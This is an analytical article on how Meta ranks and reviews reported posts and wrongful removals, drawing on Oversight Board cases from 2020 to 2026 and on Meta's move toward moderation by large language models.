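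Closing a report without reviewing it can be disastrous for the person pictured. In July 2024, the Oversight Board decided a case about an explicit AI-generated image resembling an Indian public figure. A user had reported the image to Meta as pornography, but nobody reviewed the report within 48 hours, so software closed it. Software also closed the user's appeal, according to the Board's *New Decision Addresses Meta’s Rules on Non-Consensual Deepfake Intimate Images*. The Board objected to automatic closing of appeals about sexual images because even a 48-hour wait can do harm, according to Neowin's *Meta should improve safety mechanisms for the victims of explicit AI deepfakes*.

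Meta also keeps a collection of images it has taken down and uses software to remove copies of them. But the company told the Board that it relies on press coverage to decide which images to add. Journalists may write about leaked pictures of a film star but rarely about those of a private individual, who therefore depends much more on someone reading her report.

### Deepfakes that nobody reviewed in 2025 and 2026

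A large audience doesn't guarantee a review either. On 15 June 2025, two days after war broke out between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that claimed to be a news source posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings. Text on the video presented it as live footage from Haifa, Israel. It got more than 700,000 views, and several commenters pointed out that it was fake. Six users reported it nine times, but Meta's systems "did not prioritize it for human review", according to the Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026).

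This is a predictable result of multiplying views by severity. Meta removes misinformation only if it is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, and both the company and the Board concluded that this video was not. If severity is zero, the product is zero, even with 700,000 views. The Board did want a label warning viewers that the video was AI-generated and could mislead them about an important matter. But only Meta's in-house policy teams, not ordinary reviewers, can apply that label, and they did not look at the video until the Board had selected the case. They decided that it was then too late for a label to be relevant.

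On the day the video appeared, a classifier had also sent it to a second queue, for independent fact-checkers. They never reached it, because Meta flags more possible misinformation than they can check. Agence France-Presse had already rated a very similar TikTok video as false, but Meta copies such ratings only to identical and nearly identical posts. The Board thought that broader matching could have limited the harm. This would have taken no extra reviewing time, although it would also mislabel more genuine footage.

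A manipulated protest video in a November 2025 decision had a similar history. Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook* reported that the video drew about 100,000 views and entered the fact-checkers' queue, but they had too many posts to get to it. They did rate some similar videos as false.

When the Board asked who was behind the Haifa page, Meta investigated and found that the page's administrators had broken other rules by using inauthentic accounts and abusive methods to increase engagement. Meta disabled three accounts, which took down the page and the video. It had activated its crisis procedures and assigned extra resources during the war, but it had not found these violations on its own. Even an accurate score for the video alone would not have exposed them.

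In a 2026 case about sexualised AI images, several users reported a post as impersonation without consent, and one of them appealed. No report reached a person, according to the Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Non-Consensual AI Sexualized Impersonation Under Oversight Board Review*. The institute argued that classifiers can't settle such cases alone because the cases depend on context. Software may miss that a picture is intimate, fake or unwanted, even when this is obvious to the woman it shows.

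The most recent decision of this kind concerns a Labour councillor in Scotland. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted a realistic fake video in which she appeared to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The video was part of an album that also contained a real photograph of her and other named women at a protest against the far right. The album and the video received just over 5,000 views and more than 50 comments.

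Two people reported the video for bullying and harassment, one of them the councillor herself. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026), Meta's systems did not prioritise it for human review. Both appealed, but no one read the appeals. The video stayed up until September 2026, when the Board ordered Meta to remove it.

Both reports named the wrong rule, as the report about the Syrian activist had. Meta's bullying rules give public figures less protection than private individuals, and the Board agreed that the video did not break them. But a majority found that it was hate speech, because it accused refugees as a group of sexual violence. The councillor had understandably reported an attack on herself, not one on refugees. Meta hasn't disclosed how much weight its ranking gives to the category a user picks, but any weight would disadvantage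 people who misunderstand its rules.

### Ranked too low, timed out or misjudged

In each of these cases, users reported a post and it stayed up, but the faults differ and need different remedies. One way to separate the cases is to ask what would have happened if a person had reviewed the post right away. The best available clue is what Meta's staff decided when the Board brought it to their attention.

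| Post | Views | Fate of the reports | Meta's view after the Board selected the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial cartoon | Under 500 | Software handled four, people cleared two | It broke the rules |
| Beaten Syrian activist | About 20,000 | Software closed them after 48 hours | It broke the rules |
| Fake Haifa footage | Over 700,000 | Not prioritised | No violation by the post, no label |
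| Fake video of the councillor | Over 5,000 | Not prioritised | No violation, no label |

A low rank did the most harm in the activist's case. Meta's staff recognised the violation once they looked at the post, so a higher rank might well have led to its removal. But a reviewer who did not recognise the woman might have seen only a tasteless joke about an imaginary wife.

Because of the time limit, reports ranked that low were closed without anyone reading them. Abolishing the limit would help only if reviewers sometimes had time for older reports. Otherwise these reports would wait indefinitely, though the people who made them could at least learn that nobody had made a decision. Under the pandemic rules, software could also close a job because it met certain criteria, and adding reviewers would not reopen such a job unless Meta also changed the criteria.

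The Holocaust post reached a human reviewer twice despite its small audience, and the main fault was misjudgment. Changing the ranking would have helped only by sending the post to someone better trained to recognise Holocaust denial.

The councillor's video ranked too low for anyone to read the reports about it, but reading them would probably have changed nothing. Meta's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026) explains that the company understood the words as a claim about some refugees, not most or all of them, and that the video seemed intended as comedy and was unlikely to seriously deceive people. This reading had some support, since a minority of the Board also thought that the video was aimed at the politician's supposed views and was not hate speech. Changing the order of the review queue can't resolve this kind of disagreement about the rules.

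Sometimes reviewers see a violation but aren't allowed to act on it. In a decision on celebrity deepfake scams, the Oversight Board found that ordinary reviewers were "not empowered" to enforce the relevant ban, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough*. Moving such a post to the top of their queue would waste their time. The Board thought Meta was probably allowing a lot of scam content to avoid removing a few genuine celebrity endorsements.

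### What the Board asked for and how Meta answered

At first the Board asked for very little that would change the queue. In the activist's case it noted that nobody had reviewed the reports, but neither of its two recommendations would have made anyone read them. It asked Meta to state publicly that "medical condition" includes serious injury, and to develop a policy on posts that make violence against women seem normal.

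In the Holocaust decision, the Board went further and asked Meta to confirm publicly whether it had ended all its pandemic automation, and to give details of each rule and when it ended. Meta's *Holocaust Denial Post*, updated in March 2024, said that the company no longer used automation to make up for the pandemic's shortage of reviewers. The temporary rules had included closing certain appeals that were "not prioritized for review". Meta had since changed how this software worked but had kept the COVID-19 label internally because renaming it would have been technically difficult.

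Meta described this as implementing the recommendation in full, although its reply gave no end date for any rule. The reply also makes the Board's fear that an emergency measure had become permanent look better founded. By Meta's account, the software that closed the Holocaust appeal in 2023 was by then part of its normal operations under an old name. When the software closes an appeal now, the user gets a message that Meta's technology made a standard decision "as intended".

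The Board also wanted Meta to measure how accurately it enforces the ban on Holocaust denial. When the Board asked, Meta had no figures, because reviewers label such posts only as hate speech. The company agreed to analyse some markets and share the results with the Board. It declined to create a separate label for Holocaust denial, arguing that a single label for all harmful stereotypes improves its classifiers. That is plausible, since a classifier learns more easily from one large set of examples than from many small ones. But without a separate label, Meta can't routinely tell whether reviewers are misjudging these posts.

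The Board's 2026 requests deal more directly with how a report reaches a person. After the Haifa case, it asked for clearer routes from automated systems and ordinary reviewers to the teams that can apply labels, and for Meta to set aside resources in a crisis to look for dangerous misinformation without waiting for outside partners to flag it. According to Moon (2026), in *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*, the Board suggested ways in June to make reporting sexualised deepfakes easier and more effective for ordinary people.

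In September the Board issued the councillor decision together with one about a deepfake that mocked a young Muslim campaigner. It called Meta's rules on deepfakes "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" and made nine recommendations across the two cases. Meta had 60 days to respond (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). Among other things, the Board asked Meta to prioritise AI content when users report it (Bell, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes*).

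This request would change the ranking, and with the same number of reviewers, moving AI content up the queue moves other content down. Meta would also need to know which reported posts are AI-generated. At the time of the Haifa decision, it could detect this automatically only for still images, using data that many AI tools embed in them. For video and audio, it relied on uploaders to disclose that they had used AI, which someone faking a politician's speech has little reason to do. Meta could instead let users report a video as AI-generated, but then anyone could move a genuine video up the queue by calling it fake.

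## A second queue for wrongful removals

Meta's main review queue doesn't help people whose posts the company wrongly removed. A removed post gets no more views, so it doesn't belong in a queue ordered by future harm, and integrity value doesn't count the harm from wrongful removals. The user can appeal, but the second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake.

Meta therefore has separate systems for catching its own errors. Cross-check holds back some removals until a person has checked them. High-Impact False Positive Override (HIPO) puts posts that Meta has already removed into a queue for another review. Both systems select more posts than their reviewers can read, so each needs its own ranking.

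They are also small compared with the problem. When the Oversight Board began to study cross-check, Meta was attempting to enforce its content rules about 100 million times a day. Even a hypothetical accuracy of 99% would mean a million mistakes a day, according to the Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta’s cross-check program*. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* says cross-check handled several thousand jobs a day in late 2021. If it handled 5,000 and each prevented a mistake, cross-check would have prevented one in 200 of those million mistakes.

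### Cross-check's two tracks

Facebook began cross-check in 2013 with lists of users whose posts it considered risky to remove by mistake, such as elected officials, journalists and important business partners. Until September 2020, most employees could add users to them. By October 2021, the lists covered about 660,000 users and "entities", which include pages and groups.

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported that the cross-check programme exempted influential users from normal moderation, based on documents disclosed by former employee Frances Haugen. In *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System*, Clegg (2021) asked the Board for advice on the company's behalf and defended cross-check as a way to avoid mistakes, for example with journalists reporting from conflict zones.

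When Meta's software or a reviewer judges that a post on the list track breaks the rules, the post stays up while a regional team reviews it. If that team also finds a violation, it sends the post to the more senior Early Response Team, which can make exceptions that ordinary reviewers can't. Very sensitive cases can go on to the company's leadership, so a post may get five reviews in all. The process ends as soon as any reviewer clears the post.

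That last rule makes wrongful removals rare but missed violations more common. If each reviewer is independently wrong 10% of the time, then after two extra reviews Meta would remove only 1% of the permitted posts on this track, but it would leave up 19% of the violating ones. With four extra reviews, it would leave up 34%. Meta told the Oversight Board that it generally considered preventing wrongful removals more important than limiting views of violating posts, "due to the perception of censorship".

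In 2021 Meta added a ranked track, which it opened to all users by early 2022. When software or a reviewer finds a violation, a program called the cross-check ranker scores the post. If the score is high enough, Meta delays the removal and puts the post in a queue for the same regional teams. Those teams must handle listed accounts first and review ranked posts in whatever time is left.

If nobody reviews a ranked post within two to four days, it leaves the queue and Meta removes it as originally planned. When a user report expires unread, the reported post stays up. In both cases, the provisional decision becomes final because there aren't enough reviewers to check it.

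Many of the expired removals, which Meta's software had selected for a second look, are probably mistakes. Reviewers on the ranked track reversed about 80% of the decisions they checked in early 2022, and about 70% from March to May. The rate among expired posts should be lower, since the ranker gave them lower priority. Even at half the later rate, 1,000 expired posts would include about 350 wrongful removals.

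A reversal rate doesn't measure accuracy, though, because the reviewer who reverses a decision can be wrong too. The Board found no sign that Meta tracked whether decisions made through cross-check were more accurate than ordinary ones.

### How Meta ranks its possible mistakes

Meta has named five signals for the cross-check ranker and four for HIPO, without giving the weights.

| Signal | What it estimates | Cross-check ranker | HIPO |
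|---|---|---|---|
| False positive probability | The chance that the post breaks no rule | Yes | Yes |
| Predicted reach | How many views the post might get | Yes | Yes |
| Topic sensitivity | Whether the subject is trending or sensitive | Yes | Yes |
| Entity sensitivity | How sensitive the account or page is | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcement severity | How harsh the penalty would be | Yes | Not named |

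The first two rows show that Meta's software estimates the chance that a removal was wrong and counts how many people a mistaken removal would keep from seeing the post. For the main queue, it uses the chance that a post is violating and the number of people the violation would reach.

The other signals concern how much trouble a mistake would cause. In 2020 Meta ranked most cross-check jobs by the sensitivity of the account, the severity of the suspected violation and the severity of the penalty. None of these factors reflects how likely a mistake is, so a clear violation by a head of state could rank above a doubtful removal of an unknown user's post. The newer ranker includes that likelihood, but Meta told the Oversight Board that topic sensitivity and entity sensitivity carry the most weight.

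Listed accounts don't need a high score because Meta guarantees them a review. It orders their posts by the severity of the suspected violation, with hate speech ahead of spam. These posts stay up until somebody decides on them, so it makes sense to review the most harmful ones first.

### A newspaper's post that HIPO never reached

In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, posted on Facebook that the Taliban's spokesman had said schools and colleges for women and girls would reopen in March. On 20 January a user clicked "report post" but never completed the report. The click alone triggered a classifier, which sent the post to a reviewer. The reviewer decided that the post praised a terrorist organisation and removed it the same day, although Meta's rules allow news reporting about such groups.

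The newspaper appealed on 21 January, and a second Urdu-speaking reviewer upheld the removal. Software then placed the post in the HIPO queue, where nobody opened it. Meta restored it on 25 February, after the Board had selected the case. By then, the page's administrator had spent days under restrictions, including a ban on creating public posts.

According to the Oversight Board's *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), Meta said the review did not happen because other posts in the queue had higher priority scores and HIPO had too few Urdu reviewers to get further down the list. The Board thought a news outlet's report on a matter of public interest should have scored high enough to be reviewed.

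Meta didn't publish the score, but the signals used to calculate it suggest why it may have been low. The post had only about 300 views, although the newspaper claims more than a million readers a day. Two reviewers had agreed on the violation, which a model could easily count as evidence that the removal was correct. The page had also lost its place in cross-check during a system-wide update. Entity sensitivity in the cross-check ranker depends largely on the lists, so if HIPO uses the same data, the loss would have lowered the page's score in HIPO too.

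The agreement between the two reviewers was weaker evidence than it looked because, as in the Kenosha case, a shared instruction can lead every reviewer to the same mistake. Meta's internal guidance instructed them to remove content that "makes people think more positively about" a banned group, without explaining what counted as reporting. News that the Taliban would let girls go to school could well have that effect on readers.

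### The same score in two languages

A score only sets a post's place in line. Whether anyone reviews it depends on how far down the line the reviewers get, which differs by language. In this invented example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals entering the queue each day | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviews available each day | 500 | 50 |
| Lowest score that gets a review | 50 | 95 |

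A removal with a score of 80 gets a review in language A but not in language B. Doubling the reviewers for language B would lower its cut-off only to 90, so the post would still go unreviewed. Reaching it would take four times as many reviewers.

In mid-2022, Meta had fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers for HIPO, for a language with about 230 million speakers. That number alone doesn't show how short of staff the queue was, because Meta shared these reviewers among several kinds of work and the decision doesn't give the number of Urdu posts in the queue. At the average of 133 decisions per reviewer per day implied by Meta's 2021 figures, 50 people working only on HIPO could make about 6,650 decisions a day. The reviewer count also dates from some months after the newspaper's post had been restored.

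Language can also affect the score itself. The Oversight Board worried that the cross-check ranker may be worse at recognising sensitive topics in languages for which Meta has invested less in training its software. If the ranker underrates all Urdu posts equally, their order within an Urdu queue doesn't change, but fewer of them will score high enough to enter the cross-check queue if the threshold is the same for every language. Adding Urdu reviewers won't help the posts that never enter.

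In September 2022 the Board recommended that Meta examine whether the HIPO ranker should be more sensitive to news reporting, and that it increase review capacity across languages. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet*, Meta classed both requests as "assessing feasibility". It was running tests in Urdu, Burmese, Arabic and other languages, and planned to share reviewers among its tools for preventing mistakes. Meta (2023) then announced that it had tested improvements in ten languages and launched them. These included tools to make HIPO reviews more efficient.

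Sharing reviewers between tools helps if some are idle while another tool has a backlog, but a reviewer who only works in Turkish can't review posts in Urdu. A better ranker can direct reviews to the removals that are most likely to be wrong, though it doesn't increase the number of reviews.

### One mistake, copied by software

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia commented with a cartoon of the national police crest that showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the cartoon because it matched an image in a bank of images associated with criminal organisations.

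Meta's Media Matching Service banks identify copies of an image by its hash, a string of data computed from the picture. A reviewer had added the cartoon to a bank by mistake, so the software repeated the error wherever the image appeared.

According to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), 215 users appealed removals of the image and 210 of them (98%) won. The user in the Board's case was presumably one of the five who lost. A reviewer upheld that removal under a different rule, and Meta later admitted that this decision was also wrong.

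Meta didn't let the Board publish the total number of removals. On YouTube in 2020, uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. At that rate, 215 appeals on Facebook would mean more than 7,000 removals. This estimate is rough, because people may be more or less willing to appeal over a cartoon than over a video they made.

Meta had two safeguards, but neither was enough. Two reviewers are supposed to agree before an image enters this kind of bank, so either both misjudged the cartoon or somebody skipped the step. The engineering team also received an alert around the time of the removal because so many appeals were succeeding. The cartoon was still in the bank a month later, when the Board raised the case, and Meta could not say when anyone would have acted on the alert.

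Ranking the removals one at a time would not have helped much. The Colombian user's comment had been viewed three times in 16 months, so its predicted reach must have been close to zero. The bank entry mattered far more than any single comment. If an entry removes 50 copies a day, and each copy would have had another 100 views, reviewing the entry saves 5,000 views a day, while reviewing one copy saves only 100. A queue for wrongful removals should therefore prioritize errors that software is repeating, and rank each entry by the combined reach of everything it removes.

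Reversals are a good way to find such entries, and a platform doesn't need 210 of them. Suppose one bank entry in 1,000 is wrong, and reviewers reverse 98% of appeals against wrong entries but only 5% of appeals against correct ones. After one successful appeal, the chance that the entry is wrong is about 2%. After three in a row it is 88%, and after four it is over 99%. This assumes reviewers make their mistakes independently, so a cautious platform might wait for a few more reversals.

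Reversals are also harder to manipulate than user reports. A crowd can report any post or appeal any decision, but each reversal requires a reviewer to agree. Even when the reversal rate is high, some matches may still be harmful, since the same picture may be propaganda in one post and news in another. The platform can then stop removing matches automatically and send them to human reviewers.

Meta has partly adopted this approach. Its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon* describes an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement on a cluster of matching content after a small number of successful appeals, if the ratio of successful to failed appeals is high enough. For some established banks, staff identify content with a high appeal rate within 48 hours. Meta expected more teams to adopt the circuit breaker, but it declined to set a single deadline for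 all banks or to publish the error rates the Board had requested. It argued that figures for individual banks would be confusing because other parts of the system may correct an error later. Appeals corrected 210 individual removals of the cartoon, but the bank entry that caused them stayed in place.

Meta was less willing to learn from reversals in cross-check. The Board suggested that Meta wait less time before enforcing removals for rules or languages where reviewers seldom reverse them. Meta replied that it would be unfair to base current decisions on historical rates, particularly rates that generalise about a region. This is a reasonable objection to removing a post because similar posts broke the rules, but a much weaker one to using the rates to decide which posts a person sees first, since that person would still judge each post separately.

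### Does the list protect the powerful?

The main objection to cross-check is that its strongest protection goes to people who already have influence. At the time of the Board's briefings, 9% of Facebook's monthly users were in the United States and Canada, but these countries accounted for 20% of the listed entities and 42% of the posts reviewed on the list track. Meta also earns the most per user in these countries.

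Some criteria were openly commercial, such as how much a business spent or how much revenue it generated. Meta also graded accounts by how much trouble a mistake would cause inside the company, and the top grade meant a complaint might reach the chief executive or chief operating officer. Meta had a team to make sure all eligible government officials were on the list, but it had no comprehensive system for finding journalists or human rights defenders who needed protection.

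This treatment can harm other users, because listed posts stay up during review. A final decision took more than five days on average. It took about 12 days for posts from the United States, about 17 for those from Afghanistan and Syria, and 222 for one post. The footballer Neymar posted a video with intimate images of another person without their consent, and it had 56 million views before Meta removed it, according to an internal review reported by The Guardian. Meta blamed the delay on a backlog. It told the Oversight Board that it only removed the content, although it would normally have disabled the account.

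Meta replies that cross-check exempts nobody, because reviewers apply the same Community Standards to everyone. It argues that mistakes about large pages affect many followers, and that the lists also include dissidents and human rights defenders whom opponents may target with mass reporting. It acknowledges that cross-check also helps it manage relationships with business partners.

The point about audiences is correct, but it supports ranking by predicted reach, which Meta can do for any post without a list. A large audience also makes it more harmful to leave a violating post up. The argument about mass reporting is stronger, because ranking by predicted reach would do little to help a dissident with few followers. That argument justifies a list of people at risk, but not a list of advertisers.

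Meta's best evidence is the reversal rate on the list track, which reached 90% in some periods. Most of the removals cross-check held back in those periods were probably mistakes. In other periods the rate was only 30%, so about 70% of the posts it kept up broke the rules. The Board couldn't check which accounts were responsible because Meta refused to share the names, citing users' privacy.

### What Meta accepted, and cross-check in 2026

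The Board made 32 recommendations on cross-check in December 2022. In March 2023 Meta agreed to carry out 11 in full and 15 in part, said it was still assessing one, and refused five, by the tally in an update to Clegg's post. These are the ones that matter most for the order of review:

| The Board's request | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Separate accounts listed for human rights reasons from business partners | In part, because some accounts belong to both groups |
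| Stop giving listed accounts automatic priority over ranked posts | In part |
| Consider reserving senior reviewers' time for ranked posts | In part |
| Run the queues without a backlog | In full |
| Don't leave the most severe suspected violations up during review | In full |
| Mark the accounts of politicians, media and business partners that get this protection | Refused |
| Publish the views that violating posts gain while they wait | Refused |

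On priority, Meta pointed out that the ranker already selected the vast majority of cross-check content. That doesn't answer the Board's point, because a small number of listed posts can still go first and use up the most senior reviewers' time. Meta offered instead to explore giving more reviewers the power to make exceptions.

Meta's promise about the backlog was also weaker than it seemed. On the ranked track, a key way it avoids a backlog is to let posts expire and revert to the earlier decision, and it said it would explore doing the same for listed accounts when volumes rise suddenly. This would shorten the queue without anyone reviewing more posts. It would at least end the long delays for listed accounts, since the default would change from leaving their posts up to removing them.

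Both tracks are probably still in use in 2026, since Meta's description of cross-check, updated in November 2024, includes both. Meta renamed the list track Sensitive Entity Secondary Review in April 2024. In March 2025 the teams responsible asked the Board how to extend the protection to more users, according to Turner (2025), in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. One result was more investment in Dynamic Multi Review, in which several reviewers judge the same post and the majority decides. Meta's most specialised reviewers were to continue reviewing the most sensitive material, such as activism and journalism. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 Board recommendations that Meta has answered, but that total doesn't measure how long listed posts now wait.

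Majority voting isn't biased towards leaving posts up, as the list track is. If three reviewers are each wrong 10% of the time, independently of one another, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time, whether or not the post breaks the rules. But it takes two or three reviews per post, which is hard to manage in a language with few reviewers. It also wouldn't have prevented the removal of the Urdu newspaper's post, because the first two reviewers both voted to remove it.

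## Meta's changes of 2025 and 2026: fewer automatic removals, then fewer human reviewers

Cross-check and HIPO catch wrongful removals one at a time, but in January 2025 Meta set out to make fewer of them. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company had been removing millions of posts a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. In a blog post quoted in EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, blamed the mistakes on automated systems that scanned for every type of violation.

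### How the January changes altered the queue

Meta made several changes at once. Its software kept searching for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud. For lesser violations, the company relied more on user reports before acting, although it still looked for bullying to hide it from teenagers. It raised the level of confidence its software needed to remove anything, and it switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes. Some removals now needed several layers of review. Meta also began to use large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, for a second assessment of some posts before acting on them.

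The review queue shrinks when Meta waits for users to report posts. Suppose classifiers flag 10,000 insulting posts in a day, remove 6,000 and send 4,000 to reviewers. If Meta stops looking for insults and users report 1,000 of the same posts, reviewers get at most 1,000 jobs, and the other 9,000 posts stay up without review.

Raising the threshold for automatic removal can lengthen the review queue. If Meta raises the threshold from 0.95 to 0.98, terrorism posts that score between those values either need a reviewer or stay up.

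| Change | Number of jobs | Kind of jobs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a report on lesser violations | Fewer | Insults and similar posts that nobody reports |
| More confidence before removal | More, unless the posts simply stay up | Posts that very probably break a rule |
| Several layers of review | More reviews per removal | Posts that one reviewer would already remove |
| A language model's second opinion | Fewer if it replaces a second reviewer, more if disagreements go to a person | Posts that a classifier would remove |

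Meta doesn't publish the number of review jobs, but the changes probably reduced it, because insults are much more common than terrorist propaganda.

Reported posts also tend to enter the queue later than posts flagged by a classifier. If a post will get 10,000 views and the first report comes after 6,000, Meta's ranking formula counts only the remaining 4,000. A classifier might have flagged the same post before anyone saw it. Members of a private group who enjoy insulting posts may never report them.

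By spring 2025 Meta was also using LLMs to take posts out of review queues when it was "highly confident" that they broke no rule. Suppose a queue of 1,000 jobs contains 300 violations, and a model clears 400 jobs, four of them wrongly. Reviewers then find violations in 49% of the remaining jobs instead of 30%, but they never see the four violations that the model cleared.

### Fewer mistakes, partly because of fewer removals

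Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. By the summer it had cut them by more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

Removals also fell sharply. The late 2024 figures in this table are from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, and those for a year earlier are from EMARKETER.

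| Content or accounts acted on | January to March 2024 | October to December 2024 | January to March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 7.4 million | – | 3.4 million |
| Bullying and harassment | 7.9 million | – | 5.1 million |
| Spam | 436 million | 730 million | 366 million |
| Fake accounts | 631 million | 1.4 billion | 1 billion |

The fall in the hateful conduct figure is the most striking, since 3.4 million was the lowest since 2018, according to Engadget. The changes in the other rows depend heavily on the baseline. Spam removals halved from the previous quarter but were only 16% lower than a year before, and fake account removals fell against one of these baselines and rose against the other.

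Removing fewer posts reduces the number of mistakes even if accuracy stays the same. If 15% of removals are wrong, Meta makes 150 mistakes when it removes 1,000 posts and 75 when it removes 500. Meta hasn't separated this effect from any improvement in accuracy. It notes that appeals and restored posts also declined, but both would decline whenever the company removed less.

A better measure is precision, the share of removals that are correct. Meta first published worldwide figures for the third quarter of 2025, when it reported precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were around 91% and 92%, according to Meta. In between, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals.

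Even at that precision, Meta makes many mistakes. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, reports at least 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or about 570,000 a day combined. Meta presented these as less than 0.1% of everything people posted, which is accurate but is a poor measure of how careful its removals are, because most posts are never in danger of removal.

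The Facebook count also suggests that the precision figure mostly reflects spam removals. If 36.5 million mistakes were less than 10% of removals, Facebook removed more than 365 million items that quarter, about as many as it removed for spam alone in early 2025. Hateful conduct would make up roughly 1% of that total. Even if half of those removals were wrong, overall precision would drop by less than half a percentage point.

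### Why violent content tripled on Facebook

Removing fewer posts also risks leaving up more that break the rules. In each of these reports, Meta said the prevalence of most types of violation was broadly stable. Violent and graphic content on Facebook was a repeated exception, and Meta's explanation for it kept changing.

| Quarter | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
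| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistakes |
| April to June 2025 | Higher again | Changes made to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and new ways of labelling samples |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

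Over 18 months, the measured share rose from about one view in 1,500 to one in 500. The January policy almost certainly caused part of this rise, because Meta attributed the increase in the spring of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, an admission against its own interest. Meta then changed its enforcement guidance to limit the damage.

How much the policy contributed to the tripling is much harder to determine. Better-trained reviewers may recognise violent content that reviewers would have missed a year earlier, which would raise measured prevalence even if users saw the same content. Meta could measure this effect by having reviewers relabel an old sample under the new instructions. It could have estimated the policy's effect by changing the thresholds in some countries before others, but it has published neither comparison.

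Higher thresholds and disabled classifiers probably mattered more than waiting for user reports, since Meta's software kept finding violent content by itself. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) counts more than 20 million violent and graphic posts removed from Facebook and Instagram in the second quarter of 2025, 97% of them "caught before reaching users". The 97% is presumably Meta's usual measure, the share found before a user reported them, so some users may have seen these posts.

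The prevalence of bullying, for which Meta did rely more on reports, rose only slightly at first. On Facebook it went from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% in early 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. Removals of bullying fell by 35% from a year earlier. Prevalence is based on views rather than the number of posts, so it can change little even when removals fall sharply.

Nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits LLMs that closed gaps in enforcement. The drop may be real, but Meta had also announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence starting with that quarter's report. Suppose that 10 views in 10,000 fall on nude images, and an LLM recognises and removes the images behind seven of them. If a similar model labels the sample used to measure prevalence, it may miss the other three as well,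 and prevalence will appear to be zero. Meta hasn't disclosed whether it uses similar models for removal and measurement, or how often people check the labels.

### From "the next few years" to half of all reviews

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that more advanced AI systems would take over much of its enforcement "over the next few years". Each system would first have to perform consistently better than existing methods. Meta would also rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) lists Accenture among the vendors it has used. People would still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

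Meta reported some early test results. One system found 5,000 attempts a day to steal users' login details that no review team had caught. Another found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. A third helped cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. These results are useful, but they come from areas where a model can check many small clues at once, such as a password change after a login from a new location. They are weak evidence of how well a model would judge satire or a disputed political slogan.

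LLMs replaced human reviewers much faster than the announcement suggested. In June the Financial Times reported that LLMs had already taken over about half of human review requests. At the volume Meta reported for 2021, that would be a million decisions a day. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. Insiders told the Financial Times that the change would save billions of dollars a year and help pay for Meta's investment in AI. Meta denies that cost is the reason. RMIT reports that 720 jobs were at risk at one Dublin contractor that does moderation and AI training.

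There is a good case for using models even if they are no better than people, because they can check reports that no person would have read. Under Meta's old arrangement, software closed many reports after 48 hours because no reviewer had time for them. If 100 of those reports concerned real violations and a model recognised 60, Meta would miss 40 instead of all 100. A human reviewer might have recognised 90, but only if she had had time to open them.

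Language coverage is the other large potential gain. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can add capacity in any of them as needed. HIPO's Urdu reviewers never reached the Hyderabad newspaper's post about girls' schools. An LLM could have read it the day it entered the queue, though it might still have upheld the removal if it had followed the same guidance as the two human reviewers.

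### What Meta's 13% figure leaves out

Meta's main evidence for the change is that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when acting against content that breaks its rules, and find 10% more violations. It has described its method only in general terms. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) explains that the company compares a system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deploying it, and monitors its accuracy afterwards.

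Meta hasn't published the size of the tests, the languages and types of violation they covered, or the error rates behind the percentages. It also hasn't explained who decides which answer is right when the model and a reviewer disagree. If the experienced reviewers' answers count as correct by definition, no model can score higher than they do, so the 13% probably comes from comparing the model with ordinary reviewers.

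The missing error rates matter because finding 10% more violations can reduce the number missed by very different amounts. If people find 500 of 1,000 violations, a model that finds 10% more finds 550, and the number missed falls by a tenth, from 500 to 450. If people find 900, the model finds 990, and the number missed falls by nine tenths, from 100 to 10.

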